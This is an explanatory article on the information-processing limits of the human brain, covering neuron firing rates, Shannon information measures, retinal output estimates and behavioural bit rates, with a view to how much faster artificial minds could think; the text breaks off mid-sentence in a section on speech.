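# Information-processing limits of the human brain and what they imply for the speed of artificial minds

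## Four ways to measure how fast a brain works

The physics and chemistry of living cells limit how much information the human brain can take in, how soon it can respond and how many steps a quick thought can contain. Psychologists and neuroscientists have been measuring these limits for most of a century. Because electronic components switch in nanoseconds and nerve cells work in milliseconds, a difference of about a million times, some writers infer that an artificial mind could think thousands or millions of times faster than a person. Whether that follows depends on what "faster" means. For a brain, the word has at least four meanings, and a system can be fast in one of them and slow in another.

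### Neurons, synapses and spikes

Neurons are the brain's signalling cells. In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) estimated that the human cortex contains about 19 billion of them. The cortex is the brain's folded outer sheet, which does much of the work of perception and thought. Each neuron has branching dendrites, which collect incoming signals, and an axon, a thin fibre that carries its outgoing signals to other cells. The contact between one cell's axon and the next cell is called a synapse. Lennie estimated that an average cortical neuron makes about 17,500 synapses.

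Most neurons signal with spikes (action potentials), which are brief electrical pulses that run down the axon. A neuron's spikes are all much alike, so any information they carry is in their timing and number. When a spike reaches a synapse, it usually triggers the release of a chemical that slightly raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage. One such change is rarely enough to make the receiving cell fire, but the cell sums many of them and fires a spike if its voltage crosses a threshold.

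A spike typically lasts about a millisecond, and less in the quickest cells. In *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex*, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2016) found an average width of 0.27 milliseconds in fast-spiking neurons, the inhibitory cells with the narrowest spikes in the cortex. They used slices of tissue that surgeons had removed from patients. The signal also takes little time to reach the next cell. In *Accelerated signal propagation speed in human neocortical dendrites*, Oláh, Lákovics and colleagues (2025) recorded from pairs of connected human neurons a fraction of a millimetre apart. About 1.1 milliseconds passed between the peak of the first cell's spike and the start of the second cell's response. This delay is usually about 1 to 4 milliseconds, according to *3D high-density microelectrode array with optical stimulation and drug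 delivery*.

A neuron that has begun to respond spikes only if its inputs add up before they leak away. In the cells that Wang and colleagues studied, the time constant of that leak was about 10 milliseconds. So one complete step, from a spike in one neuron to a spike in the next, usually takes several milliseconds, and summing the inputs can take more of that time than crossing the synapse.

A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it sends per second. Wang and colleagues injected current into their fast-spiking cells and drove them to an average maximum of 338 spikes per second. The average across the cortex is far lower. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts it at a few spikes per second per neuron and cites Lennie, but Lennie's own estimate for humans is much lower. He divided the energy the cortex has available for spiking by the energy each spike uses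 and got 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, or about one spike every six seconds. When he changed several assumptions to allow for spikes that use less energy and a larger energy supply, the estimate rose only to 0.94. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, concludes from the same analysis that the average is unlikely to be much above one spike per second.

Lennie reports a rate of about 3 spikes per second, which he and his colleagues measured in the visual cortex of lightly anaesthetised macaques. He also warns that electrodes tend to find active cells and miss silent ones. *Functional Characterization of Human Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Models of the Brain* surveys recordings from living human cortex, most of which fall between 0.1 and 1.4 spikes per second, though some studies found 4 to 7. An average of about one spike per second or less seems the safer estimate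 for people.

Firing rates vary widely around any such average. In *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, firing rates in awake rats followed a lognormal distribution, in which many cells fire little and a few fire a lot. Lennie notes that monkey neurons can briefly reach 100 spikes per second when a task engages them. If a strong signal is ten spikes in 200 milliseconds, his estimated energy budget allows about one in 312 human cortical neurons to send one at any moment, with the rest silent.

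### Bits, information rate and capacity

The mathematics of information comes from the engineering of telegraphs and telephones. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) treated a message as a choice from a set of possible messages and ignored its meaning. The more possibilities a message rules out, the more information it carries. One bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true. Four equally likely possibilities take two bits, eight take three, and in general the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities.

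When the possibilities are not equally likely, the measure is entropy, the average uncertainty before the message arrives:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possibility, and the sum runs over all of them. Shannon's example is a source that produces four letters with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Four equally likely letters would carry 2 bits each, but these carry only 1.75 on average, because someone who always guesses the most common letter will be right half the time.

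Real signals contain noise, and noise has entropy too. A crackling telephone line, for example, produces varied sounds that have nothing to do with the speaker. Mutual information corrects for this by subtracting the noise entropy from the total entropy of the output. Noise entropy is the uncertainty about the output that remains once the input is known. The information rate is the mutual information per second.

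Suppose a person sits in front of eight lamps, each with a button beneath it. Twice a second, one of the lamps lights up, with all eight equally likely, and the person tries to press the button beneath it. If every press is correct, each carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information about which lamp lit up, so the information rate is 6 bits per second.

Now suppose that one press in ten is wrong and that the mistakes fall evenly on the other seven buttons. The information rate falls by more than 10 per cent, because someone who sees only the presses cannot tell which are mistakes. The total entropy of a press is still 3 bits. The noise entropy is the uncertainty that remains about the press once the lamp is known. The right button has probability 0.9 and contributes 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9), or 0.14 bits. The seven wrong buttons each have probability 1/70 and together contribute 0.1 × log₂(70), or 0.61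 bits. Subtracting these 0.75 bits of noise leaves 2.25 bits of information per press, or 4.5 bits per second, a quarter less than with no errors. In a similar example from Shannon, a line that carries 1,000 binary symbols per second and gets one in a hundred wrong has an information rate of 919 bits per second, rather than the 990 that subtracting the errors would give.

Information in this sense measures how well an observer could infer which lamp was lit from the button pressed, not how often the press is correct. Pressing at random conveys no information, even though it hits the correct button one time in eight. A person who always presses the button one place to the right of the lamp (wrapping round at the end) is wrong every time but still conveys the full 3 bits, since anyone who notices the pattern can undo it. The result also depends on which differences in behaviour count. Zheng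 and Meister point out that measuring a movement more finely increases its entropy, and that only a task determines which variations matter. Variation in the exact force of a press, for example, is noise if force is irrelevant to the task.

A channel's capacity is the highest information rate it can reach with the best possible input. If the same lamp lights up every time, the person's information rate drops to zero because the presses are completely predictable, but the capacity stays the same. Shannon proved that suitable coding can bring errors as close to zero as one likes at any rate below capacity, but not above it.

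Capacities are easily confused with achieved rates. Figures for sense organs are often capacities, calculated for ideal stimulation, while figures for people are usually rates measured during a task. Zheng and Meister note that people and single neurons seldom run at capacity in ordinary life. Their comparison between the two also depends on the firing rate. Assuming about 2 bits per spike and a few spikes per second, they calculate that one cortical neuron transmits roughly 10 bits per second, which is also their estimate for the behaviour of a whole person. At Lennie's 0.16 spikes per second, the same neuron would transmit about a third of a bit per second, and it would take some thirty neurons to match the person. That is still a tiny part of the cortex, so the puzzle they draw from the comparison remains even though the two rates are no longer equal.

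### Rate, delay, depth and total

An information rate measures how much information gets through each second. Three other quantities are also called speed, and each has a value for the person pressing the buttons.

| Quantity | What it measures | The person at the buttons |
|---|---|---|
| Information rate | Bits per second that the output carries about the input | 4.5 bits per second |
| Latency | Time between an input and the response to it | A few tenths of a second |
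| Serial depth | Operations that must come one after another, because each needs the result of the one before | At most about a hundred neural steps |
| Total computation | Elementary operations per second, over all parts at once | Some 50 trillion spike arrivals at synapses, over the whole cortex |

The latency is typical of experiments with lamps and keys, for which Zheng and Meister report reaction times of hundreds of milliseconds. The serial depth comes from dividing half a second by about five milliseconds per step, an argument known as the hundred-step limit. The total comes from multiplying Lennie's figures of 19 billion neurons, 17,500 synapses per neuron and 0.16 spikes per second. The total is the least certain of the four measures. An average of one spike per second would make it about six times larger. Lennie also assumes that half of the spikes arriving at synapses fail to release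 any transmitter, and counting each arrival as one operation is a choice. Most of the arrivals may also be unrelated to pressing the buttons.

A postal service shows how much the four measures can differ. If a van carrying a thousand ten-terabyte hard disks leaves for another city every day, the information rate is over 900 gigabits per second, far more than a household internet connection carries, but the latency is a day. A motorcycle courier with a yes-or-no answer delivers only one bit, but takes ten minutes. Raising the information rate can also increase the latency. The van is most efficient when it leaves full, so the first disk aboard has to wait for the last. Shannon found the same tradeoff in his codes, which generally approach a channel's capacity only with long delays.

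Serial depth is the number of steps that must happen one after another. When two people play chess by post, neither can choose a move before the other's last letter arrives, so a game of eighty moves takes eighty days if each letter takes a day. Faster delivery or fewer moves would shorten the game, but more vans would not. If the players started a thousand games at once, the post would carry a thousand times as many letters, but no game would end sooner. The sorting offices might handle ten million letters a day and sort each one four times. That is forty million operations, but the depth is only four because different letters can be sorted at the same time.

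A large total need not mean much information either. If all ten million letters contain the same leaflet, and everyone has already read it, sorting them takes just as much work but nobody learns anything from them. Shannon gave the example of a machine that calculates the successive digits of π. Its output has zero entropy, however much computation it does, because the digits are fixed in advance and a second machine at the receiving end could compute them itself.

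The four quantities constrain one another. A response takes at least its serial depth multiplied by the time per step, which is why the chess game takes at least eighty days. Calculating this minimum requires both numbers, but comparisons between brains and machines often give only one. Suppose each step takes a machine a nanosecond and a neuron a millisecond, so the machine's steps are a million times faster. If the machine needs ten thousand times as many steps in a row to reach the same judgement, it will finish a hundred times sooner than the brain. If it needs ten million times as many, the brain will finish first.

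A large total output does not shorten the wait for any one answer. A computer system that replies to ten thousand people at once may produce ten thousand times as much text per hour as a human correspondent, while each person waits as long as they would for a human reply. The speedup factor is how many times faster a system completes the same mental work than a person does. It must be calculated as a ratio of completion times, not of switching speeds, bits per second or operations per second.

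## How much data the eye sends to the brain

Photoreceptors in the retina, a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, turn light into a voltage. A few layers of neurons process that voltage and pass the result to the retinal ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. A human eye has about 106 million photoreceptors (100 million rods, which work in dim light, and 6 million cones, which work in daylight and detect colour) but only about a million ganglion cells. The retina therefore has to condense its signal before it leaves the eye.

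Researchers began estimating the eye's information capacity soon after information theory emerged. Jacobson worked on the problem in 1951 and Kelly in 1962, decades before physiologists could record from dozens of ganglion cells at once. Modern figures for a single eye range from about 10 megabits per second to 1.6 gigabits per second, mostly because researchers study different stages of the retina, and because some estimate a stage's maximum capacity and others its actual rate.

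### The cones

A cone's voltage rises and falls smoothly with the light, without spikes. Zheng and Meister estimate the cone's capacity from three numbers. The voltage has a range of about 100 millivolts. The noise, or how much the voltage varies when the same light is repeated, is about 1 millivolt. The cone's bandwidth is about 20 hertz (cycles per second), meaning that it cannot follow flicker much faster than that.

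Differences smaller than the noise are useless to the next cell, so the cone has about 100 distinguishable levels, worth log₂ 100 or 6.6 bits. A signal with a bandwidth of 20 hertz takes 40 readings per second to describe, two for each cycle. Forty readings of 6.6 bits make 266 bits per second, which Zheng and Meister round to 270. They get there through the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the capacity of a channel with random noise:

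C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

B is the bandwidth and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power. Power grows with the square of the voltage, so S/N is 100², or 10,000. Its base-2 logarithm is 13.3, and multiplying by 20 gives 266 bits per second again. Rounding this to 270, six million cones produce 1.6 gigabits per second. Zheng and Meister leave out the rods because everyday vision relies almost entirely on cones.

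The calculation uses the full 100-millivolt range as the typical size of the signal, which raises the estimate. A voltage spread evenly over that range would have a standard deviation of 29 millivolts, and the formula would then give a little over 190 bits per second. That is still within the factor of two that Zheng and Meister allow for their rough estimates.

A bigger reservation is that 1.6 gigabits is a capacity, which the cones would reach only if each one received bright, high-contrast light that varied over its whole bandwidth and independently of the light on neighbouring cones. In real scenes, neighbouring cones usually receive light from the same object, and that object is usually still there a tenth of a second later. *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System*, a review of research on this stage of vision, describes the photoreceptors' code as inefficient for this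 reason. The cones' information rate in ordinary life is probably far below their capacity.

### Measuring the output of a guinea pig's eye

The best-known measurement of the eye's output comes from *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (Koch, McLean and colleagues, 2006). The researchers removed retinas from guinea pigs and laid them on a multi-electrode array, a grid of tiny electrodes that picks up the spikes of many cells at once. They also recorded some other cells one at a time. Films projected onto the retinas imitated four kinds of natural motion: the quick jumps that eyes make between fixations, the streaming of a scene past a moving animal, an object moving by itself, and the slight jitter of an eye trying to hold still. Each film lasted 20 to 27 seconds, and the researchers played it 60 to 100 times.

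The repeats are what separate signal from noise. Koch and colleagues used a procedure known as the direct method, which works as follows.

1. Cut the recording into bins of 5 milliseconds and write 1 for a bin with a spike and 0 for a bin without.
2. Read the bins in groups of up to eight, as words. Eight bins allow 256 different words, most of which are rare.
3. Count how often each word occurs over the whole film. The entropy of that distribution is the total entropy.
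4. Pick one moment in the film and count the words that the cell produced at that moment in each of the repeats. The picture was identical every time, so any variation must be noise. Averaging over all moments gives the noise entropy.
5. Subtract the noise entropy from the total entropy and divide by the length of a word. The result is the information rate.

The method requires no theory about what a cell signals, so it works the same way for a cell that responds to leftward motion and one that responds to dark edges.

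Koch and colleagues identified seven types of ganglion cell. Brisk-transient cells fire in short, intense bursts, and brisk-sustained cells fire for longer. Both come in an ON type, which responds when the light increases, and an OFF type, which responds when it decreases. The other three types are more sluggish. Two respond to motion in a particular direction, and one, the local-edge cell, responds to small edges.

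| Cell type | Axons in the optic nerve | Mean firing rate (spikes per second) | Timing jitter between repeats (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk-transient (ON and OFF) | 6,000 | 8 | 15 |
| Brisk-sustained (ON and OFF) | 24,000 | 6 | 23 |
| ON direction-selective | 7,000 | 3 | 18 |
| ON-OFF direction-selective | 12,000 | 4 | 17 |
| Local-edge | 20,000 | 4 | 40 |

Average information rates for the cell types ranged from 6 to 13 bits per second, and brisk-transient cells had the highest. The rates hardly depended on which film was playing.

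To estimate the whole optic nerve's data rate from the rates of single cells, Koch and colleagues needed to know how many cells of each type there are. A guinea pig's optic nerve has about 100,000 axons, and about 6 per cent of them belong to brisk-transient cells. For the other types, the researchers calculated densities from the area each cell's dendrites cover and the overlap between neighbours. They then multiplied the number of cells of each type by that type's rate and added the results. The 6,000 brisk-transient cells, at 13 bits per second each, contribute 78,000 bits per second, and all the cells together send about 875,000.

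About 30 per cent of the axons belong to types that the researchers had not identified. They assigned each of these axons 9 bits per second, the average of 18 sluggish cells that they had recorded but could not classify. This is weak evidence for almost a third of the nerve, but halving the assumed rate would lower the total by only about 16 per cent.

How the information was divided among cell types surprised Koch and colleagues more than the total did. Physiologists had mostly studied brisk cells, but non-brisk cells carry 64 per cent of the information because there are so many of them. The much-studied brisk-transient cells carry 9 per cent.

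A human optic nerve has about ten times as many axons as a guinea pig's, so Koch and colleagues multiplied their guinea pig estimate by ten. That gives 8.75 megabits per second, close to the 10 megabits per second of classic Ethernet.

### What a spike is worth

Dividing a cell's information rate by its firing rate gives its bits per spike. Guinea pig ganglion cells averaged about 2. A single spike can carry more than one bit because its timing and the silences between spikes convey information.

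A formula that Koch and colleagues use makes this concrete. It gives the most information that a cell could carry at a mean firing rate R, with time cut into bins of length Δt:

C(R, Δt) = [−RΔt log₂(RΔt) − (1 − RΔt) log₂(1 − RΔt)] / Δt

RΔt is the probability that a bin contains a spike, so the top line is the entropy of one bin, and dividing by Δt turns it into bits per second. For a cell that fires 4 times per second, with bins of 5 milliseconds, the probability of a spike in any bin is 4 × 0.005 = 0.02. Bins with a spike contribute 0.02 × log₂(1/0.02), or 0.113 bits, and empty bins contribute 0.98 × log₂(1/0.98), or 0.029 bits. The sum is 0.141 bits per bin. With 200 bins in a second, that makes about 28 bits per second, or 7 bits per spike.

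Koch and colleagues call this the coding capacity. It is a higher limit than Shannon's channel capacity because it assumes that the cell has no noise and that each spike is independent of the last. By their best fit, real ganglion cells reached 26 per cent of it, which the researchers round to about 30 per cent. At 30 per cent, the cell firing 4 times per second transmits 8.5 bits per second, or 2.1 bits per spike.

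Noise accounts for most of the shortfall, taking up 65 per cent of the coding capacity on average. Regular patterns in the spike trains take up another 9 per cent. The balance differs between cell types. Brisk-transient cells fire in bursts, which makes their spikes more predictable but also more reliable. They lose 15 per cent of their capacity to patterns and 56 per cent to noise. Local-edge cells lose 4 per cent to patterns and 69 per cent to noise. Both types end up using a little under 30 per cent of their capacity.

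Nerve fibres can use more of their capacity than this. Koch and colleagues cite recordings from the frog's auditory nerve in which fibres responding to natural sounds sometimes used about 90 per cent of theirs. Their tentative explanation is that an ear can be tuned to the few sounds that matter to a frog, whereas a visual scene contains so many kinds of useful detail that narrowly tuned cells would miss too much.

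The other common way to measure bits per spike is to decode the spike train. Zheng and Meister describe the simplest version, which replaces each spike with a curve of fixed shape and adds the curves together to produce a guess at the stimulus:

s_est(t) = Σ k(t − tᵢ)

Here the tᵢ are the spike times and k is the curve. The experimenter adjusts k until the guess matches the real stimulus as closely as possible, then calculates the mutual information between the two. The result is a lower bound, because a simple decoder may not recover all the information in the spikes. Measurements of this kind and others give 1 to 4 bits per spike across many types of neuron, and Zheng and Meister use 2 as a round number.

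### Ten megabits or a hundred

Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the human optic nerve at about 100 megabits per second or less, ten times the figure from Koch and colleagues. They multiply a million axons by 50 spikes per second and by 2 bits per spike. Nearly all of the disagreement comes from the firing rate. Ganglion cells average 50 spikes per second only under particularly strong stimulation, while the guinea pig's cells averaged between 3 and 8 in response to natural motion. The lower figure therefore describes a nerve in something like normal use.

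100 megabits per second looks high, even as a capacity. Zheng and Meister say that 2 bits per spike applies over a wide range of firing rates, but Koch and colleagues found that the value falls as cells fire faster, from about 3.5 bits per spike in their quietest cells to about 1 in their busiest. This is because rare events are more informative than common ones. At 50 spikes per second, their formula gives a coding capacity of 162 bits per second, and 30 per cent of that is 49 bits per second, or about 1 bit per spike. A million such axons would carry about 50 megabits per second.

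People act on roughly 10 bits per second. The capacity of the cones is more than a hundred million times that rate, and the measured output of the retina is about a million times that rate, so the size of the gap between the senses and behaviour depends on which figure is used.

### Time bins, repeats and test films

The coding capacity depends on bin size. For the cell firing 4 times per second, 10-millisecond bins would give 24 bits per second and 1-millisecond bins would give 38. The finding that ganglion cells use 30 per cent of their capacity therefore depends partly on the 5-millisecond bins, which Koch and colleagues chose to match the longest recovery time after a spike in any of their cell types. The information rate should depend less on bin size. The spikes shifted by 15 to 40 milliseconds between repeats, so most of the extra detail that finer bins would record is noise, which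 the method subtracts.

Kühn, Mahuas and Ferrari (2025), in *Diagrammatic expansion for the mutual-information rate in the realm of limited statistics*, simulated a neuron that switched at random between a low and a high firing rate and had to stay silent for 10 milliseconds after each spike. When they calculated the information from one time bin at a time, the result varied with bin width and was highest at about 15 milliseconds. Wider bins blur changes in the stimulus, while narrower bins, taken singly, miss the regularity that the forced silences give to the spike train.

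The direct method avoids this problem by stringing narrow bins together into long words, but it needs a great deal of data. Each added bin at least doubles the number of possible words, so eight bins allow at least 256 and twenty allow more than a million. An experimenter can seldom show a film more than about 100 times. With so few repeats, many of the rarer words never appear, and the cell seems more consistent than it is. The estimated noise entropy is then too low and the information rate too high. Koch and colleagues corrected for this by extrapolating to an infinite amount of data. Kühn and colleagues tested such an extrapolation on a simulated retinal cell with 80 repeats and found that it greatly reduced the error but still gave too high a value.

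Their own method avoids counting long words. It takes the entropy of each bin by itself and corrects for the correlations between pairs of bins:

S = S₀ + ½(ln det c − ln det V)

S₀ is the sum of the single-bin entropies. The matrix c holds the covariances between bins, and V holds only the variances. The correction is zero if the bins are independent, because the two determinants are then equal, and negative if the bins are correlated, because they then share information. On simulated data, the estimate stabilized after about 50 repeats.

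When Kühn and colleagues applied it to ganglion cells from rats, they got 5 to 20 bits per second per cell. That agrees well with the guinea pig results, given the different species, film and method. But the average of 0.9 bits per spike is less than half of what Koch and colleagues reported. Earlier studies in rabbits also found higher values, about 2 bits per spike. Kühn and colleagues attribute the difference from the rabbit values mostly to higher firing rates in their own cells and partly to the upward bias of the older method. Bits per second seems to be the more reliable measure.

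The estimated rate depends more on what the retina is shown than on how the rate is calculated. Using artificial flicker, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2004, *Efficiency of information transmission by retinal ganglion cells*) measured 21 bits per second in brisk cells and 13 in sluggish ones, well above the rates they later found with natural motion. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* cites measurements of only 1.8 to 3 bits per second in rabbit brisk cells responding to flashed spots, which contain little information to transmit.

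### From guinea pigs to people

Multiplying by ten assumes that a human ganglion cell sends as much information as a guinea pig's. The mix of cell types certainly differs between the two species. Soto, Hsiang and colleagues (2020) note in *Efficient Coding by Midget and Parasol Ganglion Cells in the Human Retina* that most of the human retina's input to the brain comes from midget cells, which each respond to a very small patch of the scene, and parasol cells, which respond to larger patches.

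A different mix of cell types alone would not change the total much. All seven guinea pig types carried between 6 and 13 bits per second, so a million axons in any combination would carry between 6 and 13 megabits per second. The estimate would be wrong only if primate cells behaved unlike any of the guinea pig types. Soto and colleagues recorded from human retinas on multi-electrode arrays and calculated how the cells would divide up naturalistic films. They concluded that midget and parasol cells cover neighbouring ranges of spatial and temporal detail, with equal stimulus power in each, and that the response properties of their ON and OFF versions combine high information transmission with low energy use. This suggests that human cells are at least not wasteful compared with those of other mammals, but the study did not estimate how many bits per second the whole optic nerve carries.

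The rarer cells are a larger source of uncertainty. According to *Cell-type specific repertoire of responses to natural scenes*, published in 2025, primates have at least 20 types of ganglion cell. About 16 of these are sparse, but together they make up about a third of the fibres in the optic nerve, and few researchers have tested them with natural images. In the guinea pig, the less-studied types carry most of the information.

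### Cells that repeat one another

The weakest step in the calculation is adding up the rates of 100,000 cells. The sum equals the information in the nerve only if each cell carries information that the others do not. Koch and colleagues state that this is untrue and that they ignored the overlap to get a first estimate. Two ganglion cells that respond to overlapping patches of a scene often fire together, and the second cell's signal then adds less information than the first's.

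Researchers long expected little overlap between the signals that different cells in the retina send. The efficient coding hypothesis holds that the retina strips out the predictable parts of a scene so as not to waste spikes on them. In *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes*, Karamanlis, Khani and colleagues (2024) tested this under more natural conditions than earlier studies had. They recorded from the retinas of marmosets (small monkeys) and mice. For the marmoset films, they used eye movements recorded from live animals to move photographs the way the image on the retina moves when a marmoset looks around.

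For each pair of cells they calculated the fractional redundancy:

(I₁ + I₂ − I₁₂) / min(I₁, I₂)

I₁ and I₂ are the information rates of the two cells separately, and I₁₂ is the rate of the pair together. If each cell carries 10 bits per second and the pair carries 18, the fractional redundancy is 0.2. A value of 0 means the cells carry entirely different information, and 1 means one of them adds no information.

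Neighbouring ON parasol cells had redundancy above 0.2, while pairs of OFF midget cells had much less and often none. Redundancy was low in all four of the main cell types when the stimulus was white noise, a random flicker that physiologists often use in tests. The redundancy appeared when the gaze landed on a patch with strong edges or texture. Parasol cells add up signals from many small regions nonlinearly, which makes them sensitive to fine contrast of any kind. A textured patch therefore sets off many of them together, including ON and OFF cells that would normally respond to opposite changes.

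In earlier work on other retinas, *Transformation of Stimulus Correlations by the Retina* (2013) found that natural films made pairs of ganglion cells only modestly more correlated than white noise did. A 2026 study of primates, *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli*, agrees more closely with the general finding of Karamanlis and colleagues. It estimates how far the cells' receptive fields flatten the spectrum of a natural scene, which amounts to removing the predictable part. ON parasol cells went 13 per cent of the way to a flat spectrum, and three other types showed no significant effect. The two studies disagree about individual types, since Karamanlis and colleagues found ON parasol cells to be the most redundant, but they measured different things. The 2026 figure treats the receptive fields as simple filters, whereas Karamanlis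 and colleagues compared the actual spikes, which include nonlinear effects.

Redundancy between pairs of cells does not give the redundancy of the whole nerve, because a cell can share a little information with each of many neighbours. *Clustering of Neural Activity* cites the highest estimate for a population, a redundancy of about tenfold in the salamander retina, where about 60 ganglion cells cover each point of the scene. *High Accuracy Decoding of Dynamical Motion from a Large Retinal Population* likewise found that a decoder tracking a moving bar soon stopped improving as more cells were added. That experiment probably exaggerates the redundancy, because a few cells can convey the position of a single bar, while a more complex scene, such as a forest, would leave more information for the other cells to carry.

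If the human retina were as redundant as the salamander's, the estimate of 10 megabits per second would fall to about 1. The results for OFF midget cells suggest a smaller reduction, although they cover only pairs of cells of the same type. The net rate for a human eye therefore seems to be between 1 and 10 megabits per second.

Redundancy can also protect a message from noise, as it does in Shannon's codes, and the retina may use it in a similar way. *Error-Robust Modes of the Retinal Population Code* (2016) sorted the joint activity of about 150 salamander ganglion cells into a modest number of recurring patterns. Across repeated showings of a film, these patterns recurred far more reliably than the exact combinations of spikes did, so a brain that reads the patterns can ignore a few missing or extra spikes.

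### Why the optic nerve has so many slow axons

A ganglion cell that fires 40 times per second carries more information than one that fires 4 times per second, so a nerve with faster-firing cells could deliver the same information through far fewer fibres. Koch and colleagues calculated how many spikes this would take, since spikes account for most of the energy a neuron uses for signalling. They imagined three cables, each carrying 300 bits per second, made of axons with different firing rates and an efficiency of 30 per cent.

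| Firing rate of each axon | Bits per spike | Axons needed | Spikes per second in the whole cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 per second | 2.1 | about 35 | about 140 |
| 8 per second | 1.8 | about 21 | about 170 |
| 40 per second | 1.1 | about 7 | about 270 |

The cable of slow axons needs five times as many fibres as the cable of the fastest axons, but only about half as many spikes. This saving follows from the capacity formula, because spikes from a cell that seldom fires are less predictable and so each carries more information. Higher firing rates also require disproportionately thicker fibres, so fast axons take up more of the optic nerve's limited space than their number suggests.

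Saving energy cannot be the only consideration, or every axon would be as slow as possible. Koch and colleagues point out that cells that follow fast motion need a high information rate. These cells can each collect light over a wide area, so the retina needs only a few of them. Cells that resolve fine detail have to be packed densely, and keeping each one slow saves energy. The large number of slow fibres would then be a compromise between detail, speed and energy.

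This argument relies on firing rates measured in isolated tissue, and cells in the living eye may fire more often. Boissonnet, Tripodi and colleagues (2023), in *Awake responses suggest inefficient dense coding in the mouse retina*, placed electrodes in the optic tract of mice, which carries the axons of ganglion cells to their targets in the brain. In awake animals, the cells fired about 20 more spikes per second on average than in anaesthetised animals or isolated retinas, both at rest and during stimulation. Some ON cells fired so fast at rest that they could barely respond to an increase in light, and signalled mainly by falling silent when the light dimmed.

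The information rate, however, was about the same in all three conditions. This supports the estimate of 10 megabits per second, which assumes that retinas in a dish are a fair guide to retinas in living animals. It also counts against the idea that the retina minimises its spikes, since the awake mice used many more of them to send a similar amount of information. Boissonnet and colleagues found that a simple linear decoder reconstructed the stimulus significantly better from the awake responses, so the extra spikes may make the information easier to decode without increasing the amount sent.

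## How much information human behaviour carries

People act on only a small part of what their eyes send to the brain. Zheng and Meister collected a dozen estimates of its size from laboratory experiments, memory contests and video games, and concluded that people perceive, decide and act at about 10 bits per second in nearly everything they do. Several of their figures need correcting, and other neuroscientists dispute how much of behaviour the remaining figures cover. Still, no reliable measurement puts a deliberate human activity far above 50 bits per second.

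### Counting the bits in an action

Behaviour has a definite information rate only in relation to a task. When a typist copies a manuscript, E and R count as different keystrokes, but an E that takes 91 milliseconds and an E that takes 92 count as the same. The total entropy is the uncertainty about the next keystroke for someone who knows the language but cannot see the manuscript. The noise entropy is the uncertainty that remains for someone who can see it, and it is zero if the typist makes no mistakes.

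Zheng and Meister's typist writes 120 words per minute, which gives

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits, and the typist's 10 characters per second would carry 47 bits. But English is very predictable. Anyone who has read "Once upon a ti" knows the next two letters, so those letters carry almost no information. Zheng and Meister use Shannon's 1951 estimate of 1 bit per character, which puts the typist at 10 bits per second. As Meister explains in The Transmitter's *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*, the typist is in effect choosing among about a thousand (2¹⁰) equally likely strings of letters every second.

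Counting predictable letters as carrying almost no information makes sense only if predictability helps typists. It does, since experts type random characters much more slowly than ordinary text. A random letter carries 4.7 bits, so a strict limit of 10 bits per second would allow only about two letters per second. Zheng and Meister mention the slowdown but do not say whether typists slow to that rate.

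Few people type at 120 words per minute. According to The New York Times (2024), the 168,000 volunteers in the study behind this figure averaged 51 words per minute, or about 4 bits per second.

### Lamps and targets

Psychologists began measuring people in bits within a few years of Shannon's paper. Hick (1952) sat people in front of two to ten lamps that lit up in random order, and asked them to press the matching key as fast as they could. Reaction times were a few tenths of a second and grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps. Hyman (1953) repeated the experiment with the choices expressed in bits, and the points fell on a straight line:

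reaction time = a + b × H

H is the information in the choice, in bits, and b is the extra time for each bit. Hyman's line corresponds to about 5 bits per second, so b is about 0.2 seconds. Going from two lamps to four adds one bit and about 0.2 seconds, and so does going from four to eight. Later, similar experiments found rates from a few bits per second to ten.

The constant a is the time taken by steps that don't depend on the number of lamps, such as moving the finger. The rate of 5 bits per second comes from the slope, so it leaves out this time and measures only how fast people choose. If a were 0.2 seconds, the whole reaction to one of eight lamps would take 0.8 seconds and convey 3 bits, a rate of 3.75 bits per second.

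Fitts (1954) applied the same idea to movement. His volunteers moved their arms back and forth between small target areas as fast as they could, in four different tasks. He defined the difficulty of a movement as

log₂(2D / W)

where D is the distance to the target and W is its width. Hitting a target 2 centimetres wide from 16 centimetres away has a difficulty of log₂ 16, or 4 bits. The reasoning is that a narrow target at a long distance is one of many places where the hand could have stopped. As *Interactive Inference* (2025) explains, Fitts's law has the same form as Hick's, with a constant for the time that each bit of difficulty takes. Practised volunteers reached 10 to 12 bits per second in bursts of up to 20 seconds, so a 4-bit movement took them about 0.4 seconds. In a later study, Fitts found that the rate stayed near 10 whether he asked for more speed or more accuracy.

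More recent experiments have given lower values. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people using a computer mouse reached 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long it stayed visible. From the point at which accuracy fell, they estimated that cognitive control, which selects what to process first, has a capacity of 3 to 4 bits per second.

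### Speech

Coupé and colleagues (2019) analysed recordings in 17 languages and found that speech carries about 39 bits per second in all of them. They multiplied the number of syllables per second by the average information in a syllable. Languages with faster speech carry less information per syllable, so the product hardly changes. Reaching 39 bits per second would take about 4.9 bits per syllable at eight syllables per second, and 6.5 at six.

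This speech rate is nearly four times the typist's, but much of the difference comes from how the two rates were calculated. Coupé and colleagues predicted each syllable only from the one before it, whereas the typist's 1 bit per character assumes a reader who uses all the earlier text. Using less context makes speech harder to predict, which raises the estimate of how many bits it carries.

Kamper (2026), in *On the information rate of phones, syllables and words*, measured how much context matters. He used language models, which are programs that assign a probability to each possible next word, and tested them on 5.4 hours of English audiobooks by 40 speakers. The bit rate is

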